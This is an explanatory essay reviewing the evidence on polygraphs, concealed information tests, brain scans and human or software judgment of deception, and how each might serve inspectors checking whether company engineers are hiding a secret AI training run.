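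Honts and Thurber also cite 215 wrongful convictions in cases that involved polygraph tests. Before trial, 44 of the innocent defendants had passed a test and 23 had failed one, a failure rate of about a third, compared with the half expected by chance. The figure is weak evidence for either side, because failing a test may have helped to convict some of these people.

### The argument since 2003

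The main support for the test's accuracy now comes from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) combined 138 datasets, many of them newer than the council's review, with 11,053 decisions in total. It estimated an area under the curve of 0.91. In 11 studies with typical results, examiners were right 86% of the time, excluding inconclusive tests. The analysis did not cover broad pre-employment screening.

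Honts and colleagues also found that the test was more accurate when people had more at stake, which would support using it on officials. But "real-world" stakes in their data occurred almost entirely in the field studies, so the confession problem could also explain the apparent benefit of higher stakes. In the laboratory experiments alone, the effect of motivation was small and not statistically significant. Honts and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the field studies used confessions, and they call this lack of variety in methods a weakness.

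In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), published before the meta-analysis, the critics Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed the research published since 2003 and concluded that its quality had changed little. They accept that the test does better than chance but consider its error rate unknown. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Honts and Thurber called the council's dismissal of so much published research "arrogant", yet their estimate of the area under the curve is only slightly higher than the council's. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the studies resemble real use.

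One attempt to settle this does not rely on confessions. Avital Ginton, an Israeli polygraph researcher, used pairs of people whose stories contradict each other, so that one of them must be lying. If the test is right with probability *p* for each person, independently, then both will pass or both will fail in a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs. If this happens in 32% of pairs, for example, *p* is 80% (or 20%, if the test is worse than guessing). Two studies using this method gave results similar to those of the other field studies. But the calculation depends heavily on the two results being independent. An examiner who knows that one of the pair must be lying, and that the first has failed, may be inclined to pass the second. If the second result were always the opposite of the first, the method would give an accuracy of 100% however bad the test was.

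Iacono and Ben-Shakhar criticised Ginton's method. Ginton responded in *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben‐Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique* (2020), and Ben-Shakhar and Iacono replied in *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph* (2021). A newer experiment, described in Ashcroft's *What the 2026 Scientific Reports Study Actually Found*, does not help resolve the dispute because it tested whether people recognised details and did not use comparison questions.

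### Deterrence and admissions

The best defence of the polygraph is that it can be useful even if its readings are inaccurate. If people believe it works, some will avoid breaking the rules because they expect a test, and others will confess when they face one. Examiners told the National Research Council that people had admitted serious crimes during polygraph tests after background checks and ordinary interviews had found nothing. Other evidence later confirmed many of these admissions. According to Honts and Thurber, the US Defense Department reported in 2002 that more than 90% of failed tests in one programme led to relevant admissions.

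The council thought that the polygraph was probably useful in this way, but there was no evidence that it got more admissions than a dummy machine that people believed to be a polygraph. If a dummy works just as well, the benefit comes from belief and skilled questioning, and it should shrink as people learn about the test's weaknesses. Belief in the test can also harm innocent people, some of whom confess after an examiner tells them that they have failed.

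The polygraph would probably work much less well on officials whose own government had ordered them to lie than on ordinary employees with a guilty secret. Such an employee faces the examiner alone, may believe in the machine, and may hope that a confession will count in his favour. An official's government can tell him how unreliable the machine is and let him practise on one. He would also have more to fear from confessing than from failing, because his government can point to the false positive rate and stand by him if he fails, but may well treat him as a traitor if he confesses. The National Research Council warned that if the polygraph works only through fear of detection, it would fail against well-trained spies who know its limits.

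The polygraph may still deter violations that need many accomplices. If each of ten accomplices had an independent 5% chance of confessing, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did, and one confession could be enough. But a government would probably choose and prepare all ten in much the same way, so if one didn't confess, the others probably wouldn't either. The argument for deterrence is more convincing for a private company in an open country. Its engineers may have no strong loyalty to a secret project, their government may protect them if they talk, and the company would find it harder to punish them.

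Passing a test could even help a violator. Gerard hoped statesmen would volunteer for tests to convince the world they were sincere, and people accused of crimes already publicise the tests they pass. Lykken thought the polygraph had protected traitors in American intelligence agencies, because their colleagues stopped suspecting anyone who had passed. A government that had trained its officials to beat the test would have good reason to offer them for tests.

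## Tests of recognition and brain scans

A truthful engineer can fail a comparison question test because the question about the secret training run frightens him. The concealed information test avoids much of this problem by testing for recognition instead of lying. The examiner uses the same sensors, but asks multiple-choice questions about details that only someone involved would know. She then checks whether the engineer reacted more strongly to the correct answers than to the wrong ones.

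People's bodies react more to things that mean something to them. An engineer who knows the correct answer should therefore react to it more than to the alternatives, whether he is calm or anxious. An engineer who doesn't know it may be terrified, but he can't tell which answer to be terrified of. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, calls this the only physiological method with a proper basis in scientific research and theory. (He is hardly neutral, since he has done much of the research on it himself.)

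### Five sites, one of them real

Suppose a defector tells a verifier that a company is secretly training a model in a converted aluminium smelter. The company says it has no undeclared clusters. The verifier shows an engineer photographs of five industrial sites, including the smelter, and asks, for each one, whether the company trains models there. He says no each time while sensors record how much he sweats.

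If he knows nothing, he still has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the smelter and seeming to recognise it, which is far too high for a verdict. The verifier can greatly reduce this chance by asking more questions. If the defector also gave the project's code name, the month it started, the firm that installed the cooling and the manager's name, each can become another question with five possible answers.

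The chance that an engineer who doesn't know the answers reacts most strongly to the correct one every time is (1/5)ⁿ for *n* questions, which is 1 in 25 for two questions, 1 in 125 for three and 1 in 3,125 for five. But people who know the answers don't always react to them, so a verifier that required the strongest reaction to be to the correct answer on all five questions would miss most of those people. It could instead flag anyone who reacts most strongly to the correct answer on at least three or four of the five.

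If an engineer has a chance *p* of reacting most strongly to the correct answer on each question, independently, the chance that he does so on exactly *k* of *n* questions is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of *n*. For an ignorant engineer *p* is 0.2. For one who knows the answers, suppose it is 0.7 (an invented figure). Adding up the relevant terms gives:

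| Correct answers that must get the strongest reaction | Ignorant engineers flagged | Engineers who know flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 20% | 70% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 84% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 53% |
| All 5 | 0.03% | 17% |

The verifier can calculate the middle column before testing anyone, which nobody can do for the comparison question test. That would be valuable in a dispute between rival states, because the false positive rate would not depend on whether they trusted the examiner's judgment. The calculation does assume that people who don't know the answer find all five options equally plausible. If four photographs show derelict factories and the fifth shows a building with new power lines, an engineer who knows nothing may still pick it out. The verifier could check for this by first trying the questions on people who can't know the answers, such as engineers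 in another country.

A positive result also shows only that the engineer recognised something. He may recognise the smelter because he drives past it on his way to work or heard a rumour about it in the canteen.

### Accuracy in the laboratory and in police work

In an early experiment by David Lykken, some volunteers committed mock crimes and others did not. Their skin reactions identified 88% of the guilty volunteers and wrongly flagged none of the innocent ones. Later results have been slightly weaker. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* cites a meta-analysis that found an average sensitivity of 83% and a false positive rate of 4%.

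Researchers in this field usually report accuracy as Cohen's *d*, the gap between the average scores of people who know the details and people who don't, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Ben-Shakhar reported a *d* of 1.73 for skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* summarises a later meta-analysis that found a *d* of 1.55 for skin conductance, 1.11 for breathing and 0.89 for heart rate.

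If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a *d* of 1.55 corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, the same as the National Research Council's median for the comparison question test in the laboratory. So with skin conductance alone, the recognition test is probably not much better than the comparison question test at separating the two groups. Its advantage is that the verifier knows the false positive rate and can lower it by asking more questions. According to Ben-Shakhar, tests with at least six questions had an average *d* of 1.99 (an area of 0.92), against 1.45 (0.85) for shorter tests. Combining several sensors also helps.

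The best results come from the P300, a change in the brain's electrical activity that electrodes on the scalp detect roughly a third of a second or more after someone notices a rare and meaningful item. The examiner flashes words or pictures on a screen, perhaps hundreds of times. *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol* describes a typical design, in which 15% of the items are the critical detail, 70% are irrelevant alternatives, and 15% are targets that require a different response, which makes the person pay attention. A picture of the smelter should produce a larger P300 than the irrelevant pictures in an engineer who works there, because it stands out, but not in an engineer who doesn't know about it.

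Ben-Shakhar reported a *d* of 2.55 for the P300 (an area of 0.96). This is probably too high, because 80% of the studies came from a single laboratory. The P300 may still have an advantage for details that people noticed only in passing. In *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test*, Gamer and Berti (2012) tested 20 people a week after a mock crime and found that the P300 depended less than skin conductance did on how deeply they had thought about each detail.

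Much less evidence comes from real investigations. Ben-Shakhar found only two field studies, both using Israeli police cases. The tests wrongly flagged 2% and 5% of innocent suspects, rates about as low as in the laboratory, but they missed 42% and 20% of guilty ones. The police had asked only about two questions per suspect, straight after a comparison question test, when suspects' reactions may already have weakened. Better testing practice might well have caught more guilty suspects.

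Japan would be the best place to find out how accurate recognition tests are, because its police give about 5,000 of them a year. The police typically use five questions and repeat them five times. As of Ben-Shakhar's review, nobody had published a study of how accurate these police tests are.

High stakes seem less of a problem here than for the comparison question test. Volunteers who had a reason to avoid detection were easier to catch, with an average *d* of 1.89 against 1.45 for the rest. The test may also detect plans. In one experiment, it detected people who had only planned a mock crime about as well as people who had committed one. In principle, a verifier could therefore ask about a training run that has not started.

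### What the verifier must already know

Recognition tests require the verifier to have details that a guilty employee knows and an innocent one doesn't. Even police with a crime scene to examine often lack such details. One study estimated that the FBI could have used a recognition test in only about 13% of the cases in which it used a polygraph, assuming that the test needed at least four questions. A verifier that merely suspects a company of hiding something has no crime scene, so it has no such details to ask about.

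The details also have to stay secret. If the verifier names the smelter in a public complaint, every employee who reads the news will recognise it. In one experiment, half of the innocent people who had learned the critical details failed the test, even after the researchers reworded the questions to ask what people had done instead of what they knew. In other experiments, innocent people who had learned the details reacted to them less than guilty people did after a delay, apparently because the innocent people had forgotten more of the details.

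Guilty people also forget details of what they did. One or two weeks after a mock crime, they often no longer react to peripheral details, such as a picture on the wall, although they still react to central ones, such as the weapon. Someone who works on a secret training run for months would remember more, but he might know very little about where it was happening, because an engineer can train a model from another city and know the cluster only by a name on his screen. The verifier would need to test him on details he would have encountered in his particular job.

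Using the test can also alert the company, because the first engineer who recognises the smelter can tell his employer that the verifier knows about it, and the company can start to move the chips. If the verifier has the right to inspect the smelter, it should usually just go there. The test makes more sense when the verifier has no such right, or when the defector's story is too weak to justify a formal challenge but support from a few employees would strengthen it. The test could also help establish who took part in a violation that inspectors have already found.

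One version of the test can be used, in a limited way, to search for facts the examiners don't know. Japanese police sometimes use it to find out where a murderer hid a weapon, for example, by listing the possible places and seeing which one gets the strongest reaction. In a study of this method, researchers told 12 people the details of an imaginary terrorist attack, and the group's average reactions pointed to the correct answer on all three questions. Another study used the P300 and included people who knew nothing about the plan. It detected 10 of 12 people who knew the plan, with no false positives, but identified only 21 of the 36 details correctly.

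A verifier of AI limits might use satellite images to choose five suspicious sites, then test whether several employees of a company react most strongly to the same one. Suppose it asks 20 engineers one question. If 10 of them know the real site and 7 of those react most strongly to it, about 2 of the other 10 will do so by chance, for a total of about 9. If nobody knew the site, the chance that any of the five would get at least 9 is only about 5%. But if only 5 engineers know, the real site will get 6 or 7, and the chance that some site would get at least 7 when nobody knows is about 40%. The method therefore needs several questions or a fairly widely shared secret. It also needs the real site to be on the list, so it can narrow down the verifier's suspicions but can't find a violation the verifier hasn't thought of.

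### From a brain scan to a verdict

An fMRI scanner detects blood oxygen. When part of the brain becomes more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows there over the next few seconds. The scanner shows only relative changes, so researchers have to compare the brain in two conditions. An experiment by Andrew Kozel's team, which Simpson (2008) describes in *Functional MRI Lie Detection*, shows how researchers use such comparisons to reach a judgment about one person.

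1. Each of 30 volunteers "stole" either a ring or a watch, then lay in the scanner and answered 80 questions by pressing buttons. They denied taking either object, so each of them lied about one and told the truth about the other.
2. The researchers compared brain activity during the lies with activity during the truthful answers. Across the group, three regions towards the front of the brain were more active during the lies.
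3. They then looked at these regions in each volunteer. If the regions were more active when he answered questions about the ring than about the watch, they concluded that he had taken the ring.

The researchers named the right object for 28 of the 30 volunteers. They had used the same people to choose the brain regions, so testing a new group was fairer, and they were right for 28 of those 31 people. Guessing would have been right half the time.

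Other researchers used a computer to select which parts of the brain to use. Davatzikos, Ruparel and colleagues (2005), in *Classifying spatial patterns of brain activity with machine learning methods*, scanned 22 volunteers who lied about which playing card they had. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to distinguish brain activity during lies from activity during truthful answers. It correctly identified about 90% of lies and wrongly flagged about 14% of truthful answers. But the volunteers had to press the button for lies much more often than the button for truthful answers, so the classifier may have learned partly to tell a common movement from a rare one.

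Two American companies, Cephos and No Lie MRI, began selling tests based on these two lines of research in 2006. Their task was much harder than the researchers' had been. Every volunteer in the experiments had lied about exactly one thing, and the researchers only had to identify which. The companies had to judge whether a client accused of fraud, for example, had lied at all.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania later compared fMRI with the polygraph directly, with some of their funding from No Lie MRI. They asked 28 people to write down a number from 3 to 8 and then deny having written any of them, once on a polygraph and once in a scanner. Three experts in each method tried to identify the number. The polygraph experts had at least 20 years' experience each, while the fMRI experts had no experience of lie detection and got 15 minutes of training. By majority vote, the polygraph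 experts were right about 20 people and the fMRI experts about 24. (A single expert who guessed would be right about 4 or 5.)

The study reported that this advantage for fMRI was statistically significant, but it reached that result by counting each expert's judgment separately. If each volunteer counts once, the fMRI experts alone were right about seven people and the polygraph experts alone about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups of experts agreed on a number for 17 people and were right every time. That is encouraging, although 17 successes are consistent with a true error rate as high as about 16%. The volunteers had nothing to fear from being caught, which may have put the polygraph at a disadvantage, and once again all of them were lying.

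The experiment that came closest to a real investigation had much worse results. *Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime* (Kozel, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which some volunteers stole and damaged discs of incriminating video, while others did nothing. Everyone denied the sabotage. The researchers first gave 36 people the ring-and-watch test and kept only the 25 for whom it worked. They could reach a verdict on the sabotage for 24 of them, and caught all 9 guilty people but cleared only 5 of the 15 innocent ones.

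Kozel and colleagues suggested that a test like this could help rule suspects out, since no guilty person passed it. But the study included only 9 guilty people, and a test that catches only about 72% of guilty people would still have a 5% chance of catching all 9. Also, if the scanner didn't work on almost a third of the officials a verifier wanted to question, the verifier couldn't simply leave them out.

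### Lying, effort and selfishness

In most of these studies, volunteers lied about something trivial because a researcher had told them to, for about $50 at most. This may matter because brain activity during lying seems to depend on the circumstances. *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow* describes an experiment in which people committed a mock theft and then lied about it in a scanner. Lying increased activity in some regions when they believed a lie detector was on, but not when they believed it was off. Memorised lies also produce less activity in most of the relevant regions than lies made up on the spot, and an engineer with a cover story may have been repeating it for months.

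The brain regions that become active during lies also have many other functions. A liar usually has to hold back the true answer and keep two versions of events in mind, which takes effort, but so does answering a difficult question honestly. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* describes the resulting problem of "reverse inference". Activity in a region is strong evidence of lying only if the region is rarely active otherwise. For example, if a region becomes active during 90% of lies and 60% of careful truthful answers, seeing it active multiplies the odds of a lie by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

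In some experiments, the scanner may have been detecting recognition rather than lies, which would make it an expensive version of the concealed information test. Researchers asked three people to choose a number and then look at a series of numbers without answering. Their brains still reacted more to the chosen number, in some of the same areas as when they lied about it. In another study, people memorised a banknote and a playing card and later just looked at them among other items, with a similar result. Ben-Shakhar gives fMRI an average sensitivity of 86% and a false positive rate of 8% when researchers use it openly as a concealed information test. He considers this about as good as the P300 or a combination of ordinary polygraph sensors, and doubts that fMRI is worth the trouble.

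Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, tried to separate lying from selfishness, which usually comes with it. They scanned 33 people as they played two games. In each round, the participant saw two ways of dividing some money, such as $10 for himself and $7 for another player, or the reverse. He then advised the other player, who had to choose between them without seeing the amounts. In the deception game, he had to say which option would earn the other player more, and he was free to lie. In the control game, he said only which option he would prefer the other player to choose, which could be selfish but couldn't be a lie.

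The researchers trained a classifier on the deception game and tested it on people whose scans were not used in training. Given one average scan of a person's lies and one of their truthful messages, it told the two apart for 26 of the 33 people (78.8%). In the control game, where nobody could lie, the same classifier told selfish messages from generous ones for 23 of the 33 (69.7%). The difference between these results was not statistically significant. Without the control game, the classifier would have seemed to be a fairly good lie detector.

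Lee and colleagues then tried to remove the part of the classifier that responded to selfishness. The classifier is a list of weights *b*, one for each small volume of the brain, and it scores a scan by multiplying the activity in each volume by its weight and adding up the results. Let *c* be the list of how strongly activity in each volume went with selfish choices in the control game. The corrected weights are

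*b*′ = *b* − [(*b* · *c*) / (*c* · *c*)] *c*

where the dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding up. This makes *b*′ · *c* equal to zero, so the new scores no longer rise with selfishness in the control game.

The corrected classifier could still detect lies, which suggests that the brain produces some signal more specific to deception. But the signal was very weak: for single messages, the area under the ROC curve was 0.56 for telling lies from truthful messages and 0.53 for telling lies from messages that were merely selfish, where guessing would give 0.5. Combining many answers from one person would improve on this, but the classifier is far from a usable test. The correction also covers only the confounds that the two games share, so it wouldn't remove fear of punishment, for example.

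In arms control, a lie detector that relies on signs of self-interest could be misleading. An official who lies to protect his country may see the lie as a sacrifice, so the detector might pass him. It might also flag an honest engineer who hopes for a reward for reporting a violation.

More recent machine-learning work has not solved this problem. *Neurophysiological Approaches to Lie Detection*, a systematic review from 2025, includes studies that trained classifiers on electrical recordings from only ten people. One of these studies reported 81.9% accuracy in telling whether people recognised the faces they saw. *Artificial neural network models* (Bhutta, Ali and colleagues, 2024) applied neural networks to spontaneous lies, using near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. This equipment is cheaper and more portable than an fMRI scanner, so it would be easier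 for a verifier to use.

Better AI will probably extract more from such recordings. But a classifier learns whatever separates the lies from the truths in its training data, so a more powerful one trained on the same experiments could get better at detecting effort, recognition or selfishness rather than lying. To avoid this, researchers would need recordings of many people who had chosen to lie about something serious, and independent proof of who was lying. Getting these ethically seems difficult. Even with a much better classifier, the person in the scanner would have to cooperate, because moving their head can spoil the data.

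### Brain scans in American courts

Parties in at least three American cases have tried to use commercial fMRI tests as evidence, and the judges excluded the tests each time. In 2010 a New York judge excluded a Cephos test meant to support a witness in an employment dispute (*Wilson v. Corestaff Services*). The judge ruled that it was the jury's job to decide whom to believe, and added that scientists did not generally accept the method as reliable. In 2012 a Maryland judge excluded a No Lie MRI test of a man facing a retrial for murder, also because experts did not generally accept the method.

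The most detailed ruling concerned Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of overbilling public health insurance for psychiatric care in nursing homes. Cephos tested him for free in December 2009. Its chief executive, Steven Laken, ran two scans, one about each of the main types of charge, and concluded that Semrau was "not deceptive" in the first and "deceptive" in the second. Semrau had complained of tiredness, so Laken repeated the second test two weeks later with shorter questions, and Semrau passed.

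Laken defended the retest by saying that his method had "a huge false positive problem" and flagged truthful people 60 to 70% of the time. He claimed that a failed test was right only 6% of the time when the person said he was telling the truth, but that a pass was "100% accurate". A statistician testified that the 6% figure was mathematically wrong. The correct figure depends on the base rate, which Laken could not know.

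The trial judge accepted that the method was testable and that journals had published peer-reviewed research on it, according to Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*. But he excluded the evidence, and the jury convicted Semrau on three counts. The appeal court unanimously upheld the decision, as Stranch (2012) explained in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*. Nobody knew the test's error rate outside the laboratory, and Semrau was 63, while the people in Laken's studies were 18 to 50. Laken also admitted that he could judge only whether Semrau's answers were truthful overall, so Semrau might have lied on some of the important questions.

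Stranch also objected that the prosecution had not known about the test. Semrau risked nothing by taking it, because his lawyers would never have released the results if he had failed. A company accused of hiding a training run could likewise test its executives in private and release only the results that helped it. If a test misses 30% of liars and each attempt is independent, a liar who takes it three times has about a two in three chance of passing at least once. A verifier should therefore give no weight to a lie test that the prover arranged in private, however good the technology becomes.

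## Judging lies from words and behaviour, by people and by software

Most interviews involve no sensors. The UN inspectors in Iraq had to decide whether to believe a scientist based on what he said and how he said it, and a verifier of an AI agreement would usually have to do the same.

### How well people do without help

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 papers and other documents, in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the truths for lies, so a judgment that somebody is lying raises the odds that he is by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.47/0.39).

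Experience doesn't seem to help. In studies that compared the two groups, police officers, judges and other professionals were right about 55.5% of the time on average, and everyone else 54.2%. Confident people were no more accurate than hesitant ones. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) reports that individuals barely differ in this ability, so a verifier couldn't solve the problem by recruiting a few gifted interviewers either.

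In a typical experiment, students tell lies and judges watch them on video. The judges can't ask questions or look anything up, so the 54% figure is evidence of how well people detect lies by watching, and much weaker evidence of how well they detect them by investigating.

Hartwig and Bond concluded that people do badly at detecting lies mainly because liars give few signs, and less because people look for the wrong ones. Of the 158 possible cues to lying that researchers have examined, most had no connection with lying and the rest were generally weak. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere still believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. But an honest engineer may be nervous too, as in a polygraph test.

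Between 2007 and 2013 the US Transportation Security Administration spent $900 million on a programme that trained airport staff to spot terrorists using 94 criteria, according to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026). The criteria included microexpressions, facial expressions that last a fraction of a second. The agency had not first shown scientifically that the method could work.

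### Questions that make lying harder

One way an interviewer can try to expose liars is to raise their mental load. In *The simple questions that can expose any liar, according to psychologists* (Day, 2026), the psychologist Sharon Leal explains that a liar has to remember his story, watch his own behaviour and check whether the listener believes him. The interviewer can make this harder, for instance by asking him to describe a day in reverse order. A truthful person can rely on memory, while a liar's story should become less detailed or less consistent.

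*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found 71% accuracy for this approach and 56% for standard interviews. The real gain is probably smaller. Timothy Levine and two colleagues re-examined the experiments and argued that the improvement depended on unreliable data. Loconte and colleagues add that researchers have often tested interview methods on small samples, and on the same statements they used to develop the scoring.

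Because liars prepare their stories, an interviewer can test them with unexpected questions. Suppose two engineers have agreed to say that they spent December maintaining servers for customers. They will have settled the dates and the tasks, but perhaps not where each of them sat or who noticed the first hardware failure. The interviewer can ask them about these details separately, or have each sketch the room, and compare the results. Honest people misremember such things too, so one mismatch doesn't prove much. The method's reliability may also depend on culture. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) cites research in which unexpected questions and sketches helped in Western countries but gave inconsistent results in more collectivist cultures.

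A third method is to withhold evidence until the person has committed to an account. Suppose the verifier has an entry log that puts an engineer at the converted smelter on 12 December. If the interviewer begins with the log, the engineer can invent an innocent reason for the visit. She should instead ask him to describe his work and travel that month, then whether he has been to any industrial sites in the area, and only then show him the log. By that point a guilty engineer has probably omitted or denied the visit, while one who went for an ordinary reason is more likely to have mentioned it.

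Maria Hartwig's team tested this in 2006 with 82 Swedish police trainees, each of whom questioned one person about a mock theft. All the trainees had the same evidence. Of the 41 who had been taught to hold it back, 35 (85%) judged correctly whether the person was lying, compared with 23 (56%) of the 41 others. The difference is large, but it comes from one small experiment. There was also evidence against every suspect, innocent or guilty, whereas a verifier would often have none.

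Some researchers also count the checkable details in an account, such as names and places, because truthful people tend to give more of them. The difference is about half a standard deviation (*g* = 0.49), which Loconte and colleagues convert to about 60% accuracy. A verifier could learn far more by checking the details than by counting them, because a liar can always add a few false ones and hope that nobody checks.

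### Software that watches the face, eyes and voice

Voice stress analysis looks for signs of lying in the sound of a person's voice. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, called it "useless" in a 2008 report, according to *Quest for Truth* (Aftergood, 2021). They added that a cardboard box covered in foil would be a far cheaper way to convince people they were facing a lie detector. They also considered radar, thermal imaging and eye tracking, and found no compelling evidence for monitoring people's bodies remotely in the field.

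Eye tracking has since become a commercial product. EyeDetect, from the American company Converus, uses infrared cameras to measure people's pupils and eye movements as they answer questions on a screen. The US Defense Intelligence Agency was testing it by 2022, with mixed results, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*. The Pentagon then commissioned its own scoring algorithm and further trials. According to The Intercept (2023), a member of Converus's advisory board said in 2020 that he did not use EyeDetect because the data were limited and came mostly from one laboratory.

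The European Union funded a border-screening system called iBorderCtrl, in which an animated guard questioned travellers while software analysed their faces. An early version was right about three-quarters of the time in a test with 32 people. With so few people, its true accuracy could have been from about 60% to almost 90%.

Newer systems that analyse video have not done clearly better. *DecepGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly judged 66% of clips from one collection, 57% from another and 54% from a third. A specialised model, *DeceptionX* (2026), reached 70% on the first collection. *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025) describes a research contest entry that scored 60% in the second stage. The paper for the following year's contest, *SVC 2026* (2026), still lists transfer to new situations and populations as a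 key challenge. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may well do better, but a verifier would need to see them succeed with people unlike those in the training data.

The Pentagon is still interested in AI lie detection and asked for $30.3 million for a detector to vet its staff, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*. But the agency responsible for vetting said its current work on modernising the polygraph did not use language models, microexpressions or voice analysis, according to Sternstein (2026) in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*.

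### Software that reads the words

Software that analyses transcripts detects lies somewhat better than unaided people do. Loconte and colleagues pooled results from 3,653 classifiers and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies, compared with 54% for unaided people.

An inspector should expect lower accuracy, because accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points when researchers tested a classifier on a different dataset from the one they trained it on, and some classifiers dropped to chance when the topic changed. The data can also make the task too easy. A quarter of the research reports used a collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a classifier could score well by learning to tell the two groups of writers apart. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers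 could fully verify.

Loconte and colleagues found that large language models did slightly worse than older statistical methods. However, they searched for studies in March 2025, so this says little about the models of late 2026. Individual tests show how much the answer depends on the model and the material:

- Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, gave eight models 200 reviews from the hotel collection. OpenAI's o3 was right about 67% to 74.5% of them, depending on how the question was worded, whereas GPT-4.1 called more than 90% of them truthful in two of the three tests.
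- Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on recordings of people. In one experiment it recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, according to Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*. It was calling nearly everybody a liar.
- Velutharambath and colleagues asked people to argue for a claim, in German or English, and counted the argument as deceptive if the writer did not believe the claim. GPT-4o and the other models did little better than chance. An engineer who lies about where he worked has to invent events, which may leave more traces than arguing for something he doesn't believe.

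In the most recent of these tests, reported in *Lie detection and language models*, the blogger Philosophy bear (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol pairs of statements in which the same person described people they claimed to like, or people they claimed to dislike. One statement in each pair was a lie, and the model identified it in 110 of 159 pairs (69%). Choosing between two statements is easier than judging one, and this result corresponds to roughly 64% on single statements. People who watched videos of the same statements were right 51.8% of the time, so the model is probably more accurate than they were.

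Philosophy bear got 87% on the same pairs by training a simple classifier on the internal activity of a much smaller language model. But the classifier seems to have learned to detect whether the speaker really liked the person, which would make it useless for questions about a data centre. Lee and colleagues had a similar problem with selfishness in brain scans.

Better models will probably find more clues in a long statement. They can't find much in a short denial, such as "I know of no hidden cluster", because an honest engineer would word it the same way. Liars can use language models too. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a classifier caught only 9% of lies after a model had reworded them.

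### What people do with a machine's verdict

Even a mediocre lie-detection tool can change how readily people accuse each other. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment led from the University of Würzburg. They collected true and false statements about weekend plans from 768 people and trained a classifier on them. It classified 67% of the statements correctly, but flagged 47% of the true ones as lies.

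Another 2,040 people each judged one statement and earned a bonus if they were right. Only 19% of those without the tool made an accusation, although they knew that half of the statements were false. Others could pay five pence to see the tool's verdict. About a third did, and 58% of them made an accusation.

The people who paid might already have been more suspicious. To test this, the researchers let a separate group ask for the verdict and then withheld it. Only 28% of those who had asked made an accusation, so seeing the verdict explains most of the increase. When the tool classified a statement as a lie, 85% of the people who had paid for its verdict agreed.

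People don't always defer to software like this. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people were more likely to depart from a model's judgment when it was confident, especially if it alleged a lie. The Würzburg result is still worrying for an arms agreement, because the governments most eager to consult such a tool might also be the most willing to act on its accusations.

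### Interpreters and rehearsed answers

An inspector from a rival state would often need an interpreter. A text classifier would then analyse the interpreter's choice of words. An engineer who understood the inspector's language would also hear each question twice and have more time to think, which would reduce the mental load.

Honest people can fare worse without an interpreter. Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that people speaking a second language give simpler and less detailed accounts, which can resemble lies. Some cues also reverse between cultures. For example, liars tend to say "I" less often than truthful people in individualistic cultures but more often in collectivist ones.

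Rehearsal weakens the methods that depend on lying taking more mental effort than telling the truth. Leal says that people who tell high-stakes lies have normally practised them, and an engineer with weeks to prepare could learn to tell his story forwards and backwards. But practice and translation don't change the entry log, which inspectors can check if he says he was in another city on 12 December.

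### Why an inspector needs answers she can check

Unaided judgment, voice stress, eye tracking and facial analysis all rely on demeanour. Text classifiers mostly rely on style, which is roughly the verbal equivalent of demeanour, and raising mental load mainly increases differences in both. Withholding evidence relies on facts, as can asking unexpected questions if the inspector compares the answers with each other or with records.

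Facts are more useful to an inspector than judgments about whether someone seems to be lying, partly because she has to convince other people. The accused government can dismiss her impression that an engineer seemed evasive, or a score from a program that her own side built. But it would have to explain an entry log that contradicts him, and other governments could examine the log themselves. Relying on facts is also better for an honest engineer. If the log is wrong, he may have a train ticket that shows where he was, but he can't disprove a claim that his face looked deceptive.

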